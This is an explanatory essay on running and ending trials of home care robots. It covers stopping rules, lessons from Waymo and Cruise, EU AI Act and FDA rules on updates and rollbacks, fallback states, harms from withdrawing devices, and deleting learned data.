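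A reasonable objection is that pauses hurt people too. A man who takes his heart tablets because a robot reminds him may miss some while the engineers investigate. A small company might run out of money after two false alarms, and then nobody gets the robot. If pauses are frequent and nearly always turn out to be false alarms, the people who review them will become careless, as carers do with fall detectors.

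The acceptable chance of a false alarm depends on what a pause involves. If the team can switch off the robot's arm but leave the reminders running, or send a nurse for a week, a false alarm does little harm and a 20% chance of one seems fine. If stopping means that a paralysed man can't eat until his sister arrives, the chance should be lower for him, and the team should arrange a substitute for the robot before the trial starts. A pause should also be easy to lift when the investigation finds no problem, or the team will be reluctant to call one.

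### What hundreds of millions of miles can show

Driverless car companies have far more data than any home trial, but the same calculation applies to them. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would need them to drive 275 million miles without a death. This is the rule of three again (3 ÷ 0.0000000109 is about 275 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

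That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which the fleet would cause about 96 deaths. The same 100 cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries, although in theory a few million miles could be enough for injuries if the cars drove perfectly.

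Ten years later, one company has nearly covered the distance. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), a Fortune article from November, reported Waymo's analysis of its driverless miles up to the end of June. Waymo puts the total at 271.3 million miles and says its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

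These percentages correspond to about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and about three serious ones where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small number, but the long-run average for that distance is still unlikely to be above nine, far below 58. The evidence is strong because the difference is large and because decades of police records show how often human drivers crash. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

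Waymo has not yet passed Kalra and Paddock's test. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, Waymo would fall just short of showing that its cars matched the average driver on deaths alone. The company avoids this problem by counting deaths and serious injuries together, a sensible approach that home robot teams could copy.

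Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software keep changing, so past miles may be less informative about today's cars. A software update midway through a trial raises the same problem on a much smaller scale. I would not expect a company to discard 270 million miles of data each time it improves its software. If every version has done well, that is evidence about how carefully the company releases new ones, but it is weaker evidence about the version now on the road.

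The human benchmarks that Waymo compares its cars with also leave out freeways. The comparison counts only crashes, so a car that drives into a closed construction site and hits nothing does not appear in the results.

Home robot teams have much less data for judging safety. Driving 275 million miles at 25 miles an hour takes 11 million hours, about 1,500 times the exposure in the 20-home example. There are also no police records of how many injuries occur per hour when human carers hand people drinks. Without such a benchmark, a team needs a comparison group.

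### How California stopped Cruise

In both of the best-known driverless car halts, regulators acted without waiting for a statistical boundary to be crossed. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, they acted because of that single crash and because the company had left out information about it.

According to Local News Matters (2024), a self-driving car stopped after running over a woman but failed to detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over. Pulling over is normally a good fallback after a crash, but in this case the car dragged her along the road as it did so. A home robot that returns to its charger after a collision could similarly drag someone whose dressing gown has caught on its base.

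On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service, effective immediately. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave no end date. The Times of San Diego reported that the department considered the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, and that the company had five days to challenge the decision.

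KQED reported that Cruise had failed to give the department full details of the collision. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million for the report that left out the dragging, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, under a deal described in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had played video of the crash in meetings with regulators, sometimes over a poor connection, without pointing out the dragging.

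Omitting the dragging made the crash look like a human driver's fault, with an autonomous car unluckily in the way, and hid the fact that the car could fail to detect a person trapped beneath it. A committee that relies on the developer's summary of an incident could misjudge it in the same way, so it should receive the original recording, up to the moment when someone reaches the injured person.

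California had earlier tried a milder measure, asking Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire truck, as InsideEVs reported. Halving a fleet roughly halves the number of people it is likely to hurt, but each ride is as dangerous as before. A smaller fleet makes sense while investigators work out whether there is a fault. Once they know where the fault is, it is better to keep the cars out of the situations that trigger it.

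### How California kept Waymo off freeways

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar driverless operation on freeways, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety". On 5 November, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that another tried the next day to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

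Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the construction closure. The department acted on near misses, mainly because they kept happening. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May, reported more than a dozen similar incursions to the federal regulator in June, made changes, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the department's complaint of "recurring incursions" despite the corrective actions.

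A fault that returns after a fix is probably a better reason to stop a trial than any set number of faults. The three cars in one closure arguably amount to one failure, since they met the same cones on the same day with the same software. But if a failure returns after the company has said it is fixed, the company either did not understand the cause or did not test the fix well enough. The plan for a home trial could require a repair after the first blocked doorway, and a halt to the task in every home if the same fault recurs after that.

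Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on ordinary city streets, Sataua reported, and was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It also suspended driverless freeway rides in other states, where California has no authority. The freeway halt is consistent with Waymo's good crash record, because a system can have a low average crash rate across city streets and still have a serious weakness in one setting. If a care robot has worked well in living rooms for 10,000 hours but has twice rolled towards the stairs, the team should keep it away from stairs and can let it go on giving reminders.

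To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has set no timetable, Potter reported, and the published conditions do not include a number of closures that a car must handle correctly. This leaves officials free to respond to what they learn, but makes it hard to tell when the company has done enough. A home trial should have a more specific condition for resuming, such as 300 correct responses in a row in a test flat. By the rule of three, that would put the failure rate below about 1%, at least for situations like those in the test.

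### The duty to stop under the AI Act

Under Article 60(7) of the EU AI Act, a company must report any serious incident in a real-world test and take immediate measures to reduce the danger. If it can't take those measures immediately, it must suspend the test until it has, or end the test. It must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system if the test ends this way.

Suppose a robot knocks a man over in one of 20 homes and breaks his hip. The company could halve the speed of every robot that evening and continue in the other 19. That might be enough if the robot was going too fast, but if it failed to detect him, slower robots will still hit people and the danger won't be much lower. The article at first leaves the company to judge whether it has mitigated the danger, when it may not know the cause and has a strong interest in continuing. The safer reading is that a company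 that doesn't yet know why the robot hit him can't know that it has mitigated the danger, so it should suspend the test.

The duty also applies only after a serious incident, so a run of near misses like Waymo's would not trigger it, and the article sets no stopping boundary. Authorities can step in earlier under Article 76, which lets them suspend or end a test, or require changes, if they have grounds to think the company is not meeting the conditions for testing.

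Restarting a test is easier under the EU AI Act than under the American device rules. Article 60(7) allows a suspended test to resume once mitigation takes place, without the authority's prior agreement. Article 60(8) requires the company to notify the authority of a suspension or termination but sets no deadline, whereas the EU's medical device rules require notice within 24 hours when a sponsor halts a study on safety grounds. A company could suspend a test, change the software and resume within two days, before anyone outside had reviewed the fix. An authority can prevent this when it approves the testing plan, by requiring the plan to include a stopping boundary for near misses and name an independent person who must agree to any restart.

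## Updating a learning system and restoring an earlier version

A team that has halted its trial will usually want to change the software before restarting. Suppose robots that carry drinks have been clipping walking frames in narrow hallways, and engineers have written an update that gives the frames more room. The update might fix the problem, do nothing, or cause a new problem. For example, a robot might wait in a bathroom doorway to give someone room and trap them inside.

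### Testing an update before every home gets it

Engineers first freeze the candidate version by locking its files and settings and giving them a version number. If they later change anything, even one sentence of a language model's instructions, they should repeat the tests. If the robot adapts in the home, they need to freeze the live version too, or they will be comparing the candidate with one that changes from day to day.

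The engineers then replay sensor data from past trips down the hallway to the candidate, including trips that ended in a nudge, and check whether it would have braked in time. This puts nobody at risk, but the recordings show how a woman moved in response to the old software. If the robot had stopped a metre earlier, she might have walked on, waited or turned round, and the recording can't show which.

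Replay also becomes less informative with repetition. If the engineers use the same recordings for every update and fix each failure they see, the software will become very good at those particular recordings. The remedy is to hold back some cases that the engineers never see.

The next step is silent running, also called shadow mode. Both versions receive live data in the home, but only the old one controls the robot. Suppose the robots pass someone 1,000 times in a week and the two versions choose differently 40 times. An engineer can review those 40 cases closely, but reviewing all 1,000 that way would be impractical. She will still miss cases where both versions are wrong, such as when neither detects a black walking frame against a dark rug. Silent running works well for single judgements, such as whether a thud was a fall. It works less well for movement, because the new version's choices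 never affect what happens next.

Only a partial release shows how people react to an update. The team might install it in three of its 20 homes for two weeks, choosing homes where a carer is present and at least one person uses a walking frame. If each robot runs for four hours a day, the trial produces 168 robot-hours. Even if the new version caused three near misses per 1,000 hours, there would be about a 60% chance of seeing none, so a partial release is poor at measuring rare harms. But a fault that affects half of all homes has an 88% chance of appearing in at least one of the three, and the update reaches only three households instead of 20.

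The other 17 homes provide a comparison over the same fortnight, which helps if a heatwave or a holiday has changed everyone's routine. The team should also compare the update with the original version. Suppose a fall detector catches 95% of falls, and the team accepts any update that loses no more than one percentage point compared with the previous version. After ten accepted updates, the detector could be catching only 85%.

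If the update meets criteria written beforehand, the team can extend it to ten homes and then to all of them, restarting the safety count each time. Otherwise the team restores the earlier version in the three homes. When a fault is urgent, the team will be tempted to skip these steps, but it is usually better to stop the robots from carrying drinks for a fortnight than to send a hurried fix to every home at once.

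### What a rollback has to restore

To roll back a robot fully, the team has to store everything that shaped its behaviour, not only the old program. But the team shouldn't always restore the old copy of everything.

| Stored item | Example | During a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Model and program | The software that recognises walking frames | Restore the old version |
| Settings | Speed limits, alarm thresholds, a language model's written instructions | Restore the ones that the team tested with that version |
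| Maps | Where the robot expects doors and furniture | Check against the home as it is now |
| Learned preferences | Which side a woman likes her cup on | Keep, unless the faulty version may have corrupted them |
| The user's instructions | "Stay out of the bedroom", or a new time for tablets | Keep the latest |

Instructions from the user, and from anyone managing their care, belong in a separate dated file that survives a rollback. Suppose a man tells his robot on Wednesday to stay out of his bedroom, and on Thursday his doctor moves his tablets from morning to evening. On Friday the team restores Monday's backup, which contains neither change. That night the robot enters his bedroom, and the next morning it reminds him to take the tablets he should now take in the evening.

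The old program must also be able to read that file, and it may not be able to if the update changed the format. Teams should check this by rehearsing a rollback on a spare robot. Each robot should also keep a copy of its previous version on board, because it can't download one when the home internet connection fails. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the team can restore the old model only while the supplier still offers it, so the contract should guarantee access to it until the trial ends.

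A user whose robot loses its learned preferences may have to spend a long time teaching it again. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis to judge videos of a robot preparing a meal. Comparing every pair of options would have taken 153 judgements, and participants completed about 41 in the 30 minutes allowed. Commenting in their own words took just over six minutes. Someone who had taught a robot through pairwise comparisons might reasonably refuse to repeat them after a failed rollback erased the results.

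The same study suggests a better way to store preferences. A language model turned each person's comments into short decision trees, such as one that keeps the robot further away when it approaches from the side. Engineers can read such a tree, compare it with last month's and restore it exactly, which is much harder when the preferences are spread through a neural network. A second language model scored ten candidate sets of trees, and the system was designed to halt for human review if none had a perfect score. This model checked only the trees' structure, and a well-formed tree can still make a robot approach too fast, so Shankar and colleagues also asked occupational therapists to judge the results.

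### The FDA's change control plan

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally has to return to FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the maker get a set of future changes approved in advance. FDA described these plans for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current guidance under the same title in August 2025. In both versions, a plan has the same three parts.

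Suppose a company sells a fall detector as a medical device and wants to reduce its false alarms. Its plan would contain:

- A description of the changes. The company might say that it will retrain the detector twice a year, aiming for one false alarm a month while still catching at least 93% of falls.
- A protocol for making and testing them. This covers the new data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. If the new detector fails and the company can't resolve the failure, it must record the failure and not release the change.
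- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. One update might make the detector ignore soft thuds, and another might make it wait longer for someone to get up. Each could be harmless alone, but a slow slide onto a carpet might escape notice once both are in place.

Planned changes must keep the device within its intended use, and FDA recommends that they be few, specific and testable. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker of hospital monitoring software may retrain it to give fewer false alarms. If the maker finds that the software can also predict a patient's decline, it needs a new application to claim this. Another maker would need a new application before offering its skin-lesion software directly to patients rather than to doctors. A company whose fall detector learned to predict falls would probably need one too.

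Even a change listed in the plan needs a new application if the maker tests it differently from the way it promised. FDA gives the example of software that recommends ventilator settings, including for people at home. Its maker had to judge the results against a different standard from the one in its protocol. Changing the plan generally needs approval too. These restrictions are sensible because they stop a company from relaxing its own pass marks after seeing the results.

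The guidance also covers continuous adaptation, though FDA says that automatic changes add complexity and suggests that makers set boundaries on them. This is difficult because the rest of the guidance relies on someone testing each change before release, which nobody can do every time a robot adjusts a reminder in one home. A maker could instead test the whole permitted range, for example by checking that a reminder is safe up to 30 minutes early or late, and prevent the robot from going outside it. This works for one or two settings but becomes impractical for ten that interact.

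FDA had little experience to draw on when it wrote this. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the US market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time. That description seems to leave out devices like the bionic pancreas, which FDA cleared in 2023 and which adapts its dosing within fixed limits.

### Devices under trial and FDA action in 2026

A device still under trial can't have an authorised change control plan, because FDA approves these plans only as part of an application to market a device. The sponsor of a significant-risk trial must instead follow the rules on investigational devices, which generally require FDA's approval for changes to the trial plan. The sponsor can change the device's design in response to what it learns during the trial without prior approval, provided that the change doesn't significantly alter the design or how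 the device works and that it notifies FDA within five working days. An update that helps a robot recognise a walking frame more reliably might qualify, but one that teaches it to lift people would not.

A maker that already has a plan for changes may need volunteers to test them. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, an ethics board member asked whether such tests would need the same approvals as a new trial. An FDA official replied that it depends on the case, but that most tests would probably not pose a significant risk. The ethics board would still be involved.

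A trial team can still use the format by including a description of likely updates, the tests for each and an impact assessment in the plan it sends to the ethics board. The document would not have the legal effect of an authorised plan, but the board could agree in advance which updates it wants to review. The team would also have most of the material for a real plan when it applied to sell the robot.

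Few companies use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reported that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. Of the devices with a plan for telling users about changes, 70% relied on labels or instructions for use and 30% on direct correspondence, with some using more than one method. Revised instructions may suit a radiologist, but they will do little to help a man with dementia whose robot now approaches from the other side.

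Rollback gets little attention. FDA's 2024 text ends a long list of questions for makers by asking whether they will have criteria or a plan for rollback, "if applicable". It seems applicable to any device in someone's home. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, list rollback plans among the things that update procedures should cover under the August 2025 guidance.

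FDA's main relevant action in 2026 was a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper, published in August, asked for comments on how to assess the devices' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), FDA's paper ranks devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. A robot that answers questions about pills while nobody else is home would rank fairly high on both. The paper doesn't change any rules. It drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

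The FDA also planned to finalise separate guidance on change control plans for all medical devices in 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. Other countries may follow, as RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reported that an international forum of device regulators had finalised a document on how agencies can adopt such plans.

### What a rollback can't undo

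Restoring an earlier version of a robot's software doesn't undo harm the robot has already caused, such as a broken wrist. If it has told a visiting neighbour about a woman's diagnosis, the neighbour will still know it. A missed dose may also be impossible to make up safely, because with some medicines taking two tablets the next day is more dangerous than having skipped one. A rollback plan therefore needs someone to ring the pharmacist, check whether the robot sent messages or cancelled appointments, and tell the participant what happened.

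By the time the team restores an earlier version, the participant will also have changed. Suppose the new version always stops to let a woman with a walking frame go first. After a month, she no longer looks for the robot before stepping into the hallway. The team then finds that the new version sometimes forgets reminders, so it restores the old one, which doesn't stop for her. The old version's software is unchanged, but its good safety record comes from a time when she watched out for the robot, so it is now more dangerous for her than it used to be.

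The team should treat a rollback as another change to the system by telling the user about it, showing her the old behaviour again and watching more closely for a few days. The team could also keep the robot out of the hallway while she gets used to the restored version. If a user can't remember the explanation and the fault is minor, repairing the new version may be safer than restoring the old one.

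Learning can also spread a problem beyond the home where it began. If one impatient son keeps telling his mother's robot to hurry, and the developer trains a shared model on data from every home, all 20 robots could start to move a little faster. Resetting the mother's robot would leave the other 19 unchanged. The developer could return every home to the last model trained without the son's data, but the robots would lose whatever else they had learned since. It could instead retrain the model without his data, but the new version would have no safety record and the developer would have to repeat all the tests. Either way, the developer needs a record of which homes' data went into each version.

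Restoring an earlier version may bring back a security hole that the update closed, or the fault that the update was meant to fix. If both versions are unsafe at the same task, the team should disable that task.

### Fallback states and when stopping is dangerous

A rollback takes time to arrange, so a system also needs a fallback state it can enter immediately. The best one depends on what the system was doing when it failed.

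In San Francisco, a Cruise driverless car misunderstood its situation after a crash and made the crash worse by pulling over, which is the usual fallback for driverless cars. A fallback can fail this way when the fault that triggers it has also damaged the information it relies on. A car or robot that can't tell what it has just hit should stay where it is until a person has looked, unless staying is clearly dangerous too.

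The preset dosing that an insulin pump returns to when its sensor fails can go out of date. If an automated system has been choosing a woman's doses for a year and she has lost 10 kilograms in that time, the preset doses may now be too high and could cause low glucose on the first night she needs them. Her clinic should review them regularly, even though she hardly ever uses them. A carer who has agreed to take over when a robot fails but hasn't practised since the first week should also have their skills checked regularly.

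Stopping is most dangerous when a robot is supporting someone's weight. Suppose a robot is lifting a man from his bed to his wheelchair and loses track of his position. He will fall if the motors relax, and if they lock he will hang in the air until somebody comes, perhaps in pain or struggling to breathe. The robot needs to lower him slowly onto the nearest surface that can hold him. This requires enough reserve battery power, a brake that holds if the power fails, and a release that a carer can work by hand, like those on ordinary patient hoists. The robot should not begin a lift unless it could lower him safely from every point along the way.

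The danger is less obvious with simpler robots. One that freezes while holding a kettle leaves boiling water within reach. If a robot goes silent when the internet fails, a man waiting for its reminder may think it is working normally. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that basic functions keep running without a network connection and that the system clearly flag which services are delayed or unavailable. For someone who can't read the screen, a phone call to a neighbour would be better than a warning light.

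Updates can break fallbacks too. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will check critical safety features, such as alarms, after an update. A simple precaution is to keep the emergency controls in separate software that ordinary updates can't change. The team should still trigger each fallback in a laboratory before every release, because a change to the arm's normal speed or grip can alter what happens when it stops.

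### Reversible decisions and Article 60a

Article 60(4)(k) of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to effectively reverse and disregard a tested system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. Article 60a omits this condition for machinery because it carries over only points (d) to (j) of Article 60(4). The condition therefore applies to a high-risk medical robot but not to a high-risk housework robot that counts as machinery, even if both use the same arm for the same task.

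Article 60a doesn't explain the omission. A plausible reason is that the article covers machines that act physically, including cars and aircraft. Requiring reversibility makes sense for software that ranks job applicants, because an employer can discard the ranking and start again. But a robot can't undo spilling tea in someone's lap. Read literally, the condition would rule out most tests of physical robots.

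Ignoring reversibility altogether seems a mistake, because many of a robot's decisions can be reversed. A carer should be able to correct a robot that has wrongly recorded that a man took his tablets, or cancel its message telling his daughter that she doesn't need to visit. The man should be able to call off an arm movement before it starts. It also matters whether he can disregard the robot. He can ignore a spoken reminder, but not a machine blocking his way to the toilet.

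Other parts of Article 60a offer some protection. National frameworks must keep Article 60's rules on oversight, withdrawal and recall, and must ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. An authority could rely on that second duty to insist that people can cancel a robot's actions, but a company could reply that legislators deliberately left this condition out.

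Machinery law may not fill the gap. EU machinery rules due to apply from January 2027 require that people can correct a self-evolving machine at any time to keep it safe, but these rules mainly cover products going on sale. Article 60a requires tests to comply with the applicable product rules, but also prevents those rules from hindering testing where that is necessary. It is therefore debatable how much of machinery law a prototype in someone's home must meet.

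Each country that allows such tests can set its own rule. A workable one would depend on how hard an action is to undo. A robot could speak or drive across a room without asking, as long as anyone present could stop it. It could move someone's belongings if it kept a record of where they had been. Before an action that nobody can undo, such as giving medicine or lifting a person, the robot would have to ask for confirmation, and the team would have to show that it could safely interrupt the action partway through. If the participant can't give meaningful confirmation, a carer in the room would have to.

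A similar rule would help with medical robots, which have the opposite problem. An authority that applied Article 60(4)(k) literally might refuse to allow a test of a feeding arm, because a swallowed mouthful of food can't be reversed. The sensible reading is that the user must be able to refuse each spoonful before it reaches their lips and make the arm back away at any moment. A company testing such an arm should include that reading in its plan and get the authority's agreement before the first meal.

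## Withdrawing the system when a trial ends

At the end of a trial the team usually takes the robot away, whereas a rollback leaves it in the home. Removing the robot can harm people even if the robot never has. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, a report from a meeting on electrical brain implants, uses the term "deprivation harms" for what happens when people lose an experimental device that had restored an ability or controlled an illness.

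### How removal causes harm

Families rearrange care around a robot. If the New Hampshire team takes back its robot, Robbie, Brenda Marquis must either leave her husband alone while she shops or go back to ordering groceries online. Other changes are harder to reverse. If a family cancelled a morning carer because the robot handled the medication, the agency may have given the slot to someone else.

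People can also lose skills when a robot takes over a task. No home robot study described so far has measured this, but there is some evidence from doctors. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found growths 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain the drop. A person with dementia might also lose a skill whether or not a robot took over the task, but would have less chance of relearning it.

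Participants also become attached to the robots. After less than two months with his robot, one Hangzhou participant, who plays board games with it after lunch, told Zhejiang Online that he was used to having it there and would probably be sorry to lose it. When researchers asked participants after the first month whether the robots were more like appliances or companions with ideas of their own, most chose companions. The published plans for the three-year project do not cover who keeps the robots when it ends.

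Users can remain attached to a system after its novelty wears off. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Anthony Niemiec, a widower who has lived for about four years with ElliQ, a tabletop robot that greets him each morning and asks how he slept. One contented owner doesn't show what is typical, but even a small trial may include someone like him.

### Two implants whose makers ran out of money

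The Argus II, made by the American company Second Sight, let blind people see patches of light and dark through electrodes on the retina. According to Upworthy Science, the company cut nearly 80% of its staff in March 2020 and announced it would wind down, leaving about 350 users unsure what to do if their implants failed. Ross Doerr heard the news from a vision therapist who was losing her job. Science Friday reported that Terry Byland, who had helped test the technology and had an implant in each eye, also found out second-hand.

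Later that year, one user's video processor shattered and he had to find a refurbished one by asking around. Fierce Biotech reported that Second Sight still had a few external parts and advised doctors remotely, but no longer offered repairs. Doerr has mostly stopped using his implant, partly because he is afraid of wearing it out, though a record of device failures would class his implant as working. The owner of a robot with no spare parts might also stop using it for fear of wearing it out.

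Most Argus II users had an approved product, but Rita Leggett was in a trial. She had epilepsy from birth and had tried many treatments without lasting success, the Star-Telegram reported. At 49, she became the 14th of 15 patients to test an implant that warned of seizures, according to *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*. The maker, NeuroVista, spent about $70 million and then could not raise enough further investment. Leggett wanted to keep the implant, and the team let her keep it as long as they could before a surgeon removed it.

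The team had a medical reason for removing the device. If the battery had run out or the site had become infected, the company would no longer have been there to help. But Leggett felt she had left part of herself behind. She now has to guess from her own sensations whether to take medication, and sometimes asks her husband. Other participants have been willing to take out second mortgages to keep a device, according to a review by Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025), *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*.

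### Moxie and other companions that disappeared

Moxie, a small robot, helped children practise social skills such as taking turns. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* explained that its conversations depended on AI running on remote servers. When its maker, Embodied, ran out of money in late 2024, the robots in tens of thousands of homes therefore faced losing their main function at the same time. Longreads (2026), introducing an article by Sara Harrison in MIT Technology Review, quotes a parent who hoped for "a couple days to say goodbye".

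Embodied sent parents a letter to help them explain the shutdown, and released OpenMoxie, software meant to keep the robots working without the company. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) criticises OpenMoxie for arriving at the last minute, with little support, and for demanding too much technical skill. *Rip Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's announcements and users' reactions online, and concludes that the emotional and technical work of ending the relationship fell on parents. An older person who lives alone may have nobody to do that work.

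Millions of people in China had a similar experience with chatbots in July 2026. Two large platforms gave ten days' notice and then closed their customised AI characters on the day new rules on companion services took effect, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She told Fu (2026), in *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*, that she never got to say goodbye.

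In October, the American chatbot company Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. It kept its service running while it looked for a buyer, but warned that the service might close if nobody wanted to run it, as Gil (2026) reported in *Character.AI Files for Bankruptcy Weeks After Disney Hired Its Former CEO*. A robot trial that relies on another company's model could end because that company closes, even if the robot's maker is financially sound.

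### What an exit plan contains

The team needs an exit plan before anyone joins, because people can't sensibly agree to a trial without knowing how it will end. For implant trials, *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* (van Stuijvenberg, Bassil and colleagues, 2026) recommends telling participants, both beforehand and during the trial, what care will follow, what removal might cost them, and that the trial could end early for lack of money.

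Suppose a robot brings a man lunch and reminds him to take his tablets. The team can withdraw it in stages, much as it introduced it:

1. Two months before the end, the team tells him and his carer the date, and a meal service takes over lunch.
2. A fortnight later, the robot reminds him only if he hasn't opened his tablet box by 9:30.
3. After another fortnight, the robot stays silent while a nurse checks the box each day.
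4. If he has taken no more than one late dose in two weeks, the team collects the robot. If he has taken more, it first arranges an automatic dispenser or a daily visit.

This schedule won't work if a dangerous fault forces the team to remove the robot overnight, so whoever has agreed to fill in during a pause must also be able to take over for longer.

Tapering may be a poor way to end companionship. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analysed online communities of people who had lost AI companions. Users who thought the change in their companion was reversible got stuck trying to fix it, while those who ended the relationship themselves felt more closure. People who post about such losses are probably more upset than most, and those who choose to leave may have been less attached. Still, a robot that talks a little less each week could easily seem broken. It is probably kinder to set a definite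 last day and let the participant choose it from a range of dates and switch off the robot.

Some participants will keep the system and will need spare parts, someone to call for help, and security updates. Without updates, a robot with a camera becomes easier to break into as people discover flaws in its software. If the team can't supply them, it should disconnect the robot from the internet before handing it over, though the robot will then be useful only if its main functions work offline.

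The last part of the plan is to check on the participant after the system is removed. If the team stops counting adverse events on the day of removal, it will miss a participant who forgets his heart tablets ten days later and ends up in hospital. The team could visit after a week and again after three months, repeat the pre-trial tests of everyday skills, and ask how many hours of care the family now provides.

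### What the rules require

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for medical research, addresses the end of a trial most directly. Article 34 of the 2024 version requires sponsors and researchers to arrange beforehand for participants to keep receiving an intervention that they still need and that the trial has found beneficial and reasonably safe, unless an ethics committee approves an exception. Requiring the trial to find a benefit is a problem for home robots, because a study in nine homes without a comparison group can hardly establish one. Its sponsor could therefore argue that the duty never arises, however much a participant has come to depend on the robot.

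The other rules cover different parts of the problem.

| Rules | What they require at the end | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU device trials | A plan for follow-up and for any extra care that taking part has made necessary, plus insurance or a similar arrangement for harm | No general right to keep the device |
| EU consumer law | Sellers must supply updates, including security updates, for as long as a buyer can reasonably expect | A free loan is not a sale |
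| Article 60 of the EU AI Act | A procedure for promptly recalling the system if the company ends a test because of a serious incident | No duty to replace the help it gave |
| China's companion AI rules | Notice before a service ends, or a prompt announcement if notice is impossible | No minimum period |

If a woman relies on a robot to help her out of bed, a prompt recall under Article 60 could leave her unable to get up. An authority can address this when it approves the testing plan by asking who will help her on the day the robot is removed.

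In the United States, sponsors decide much of what happens when a trial ends. Ethics boards may approve an implant trial that has no plan for care afterwards, according to *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, and insurers may refuse to pay for maintenance because the device is still experimental. Consumer law also helps little once a company has failed, since a buyer with a valid claim has to join the other creditors. Yang and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a right-to-repair law for companion robots.

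### Deleting data and removing what a model learned

When the robot leaves, the developer may still hold recordings, logs and backups, some of them on contractors' computers. It can delete these if it knows where they are. Before deleting them, it should offer the participant a copy, since people may want their conversations, and a list of learned preferences could help the next carer. Under China's companion AI rules, users can copy and delete their past chats. Doubao, one of the services that closed in July, gave users three months to save theirs, but The Next Web quoted a complaint that there was no easy way to export them.

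Recital 141 of the EU AI Act, as published on the AI Act Service Desk, ties deletion of personal data to withdrawal of consent. Someone who completes the trial would therefore have to rely on general data protection law for deletion, and that law makes exceptions for research. A company can avoid this difference in treatment by offering everyone the same deletion on the last day.

Erasing recordings does not change a model already trained on them, because they have already shaped its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, therefore lists learned models alongside user data among the things to delete or archive when retiring a robot. It also includes support for people who have become attached to the robot.

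If a model learned from only one home, the developer can delete it. Removing one home's data from a model that learned from 20 is harder. The surest method is to retrain the model without that data, but this takes a lot of computing. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues described a method that needs less retraining, in which the developer divides the data into groups, trains a separate model on each, and combines their outputs. With 20 homes in five groups of four, removing one home's data means retraining only one of the five models. But each model has learned from only four homes, so the combination may be less accurate.

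Developers can also adjust the existing parameters to weaken the effect of particular data. This is faster, but it is hard to prove that no effect remains. A company that uses such a method shouldn't tell participants that their data is gone from the model.

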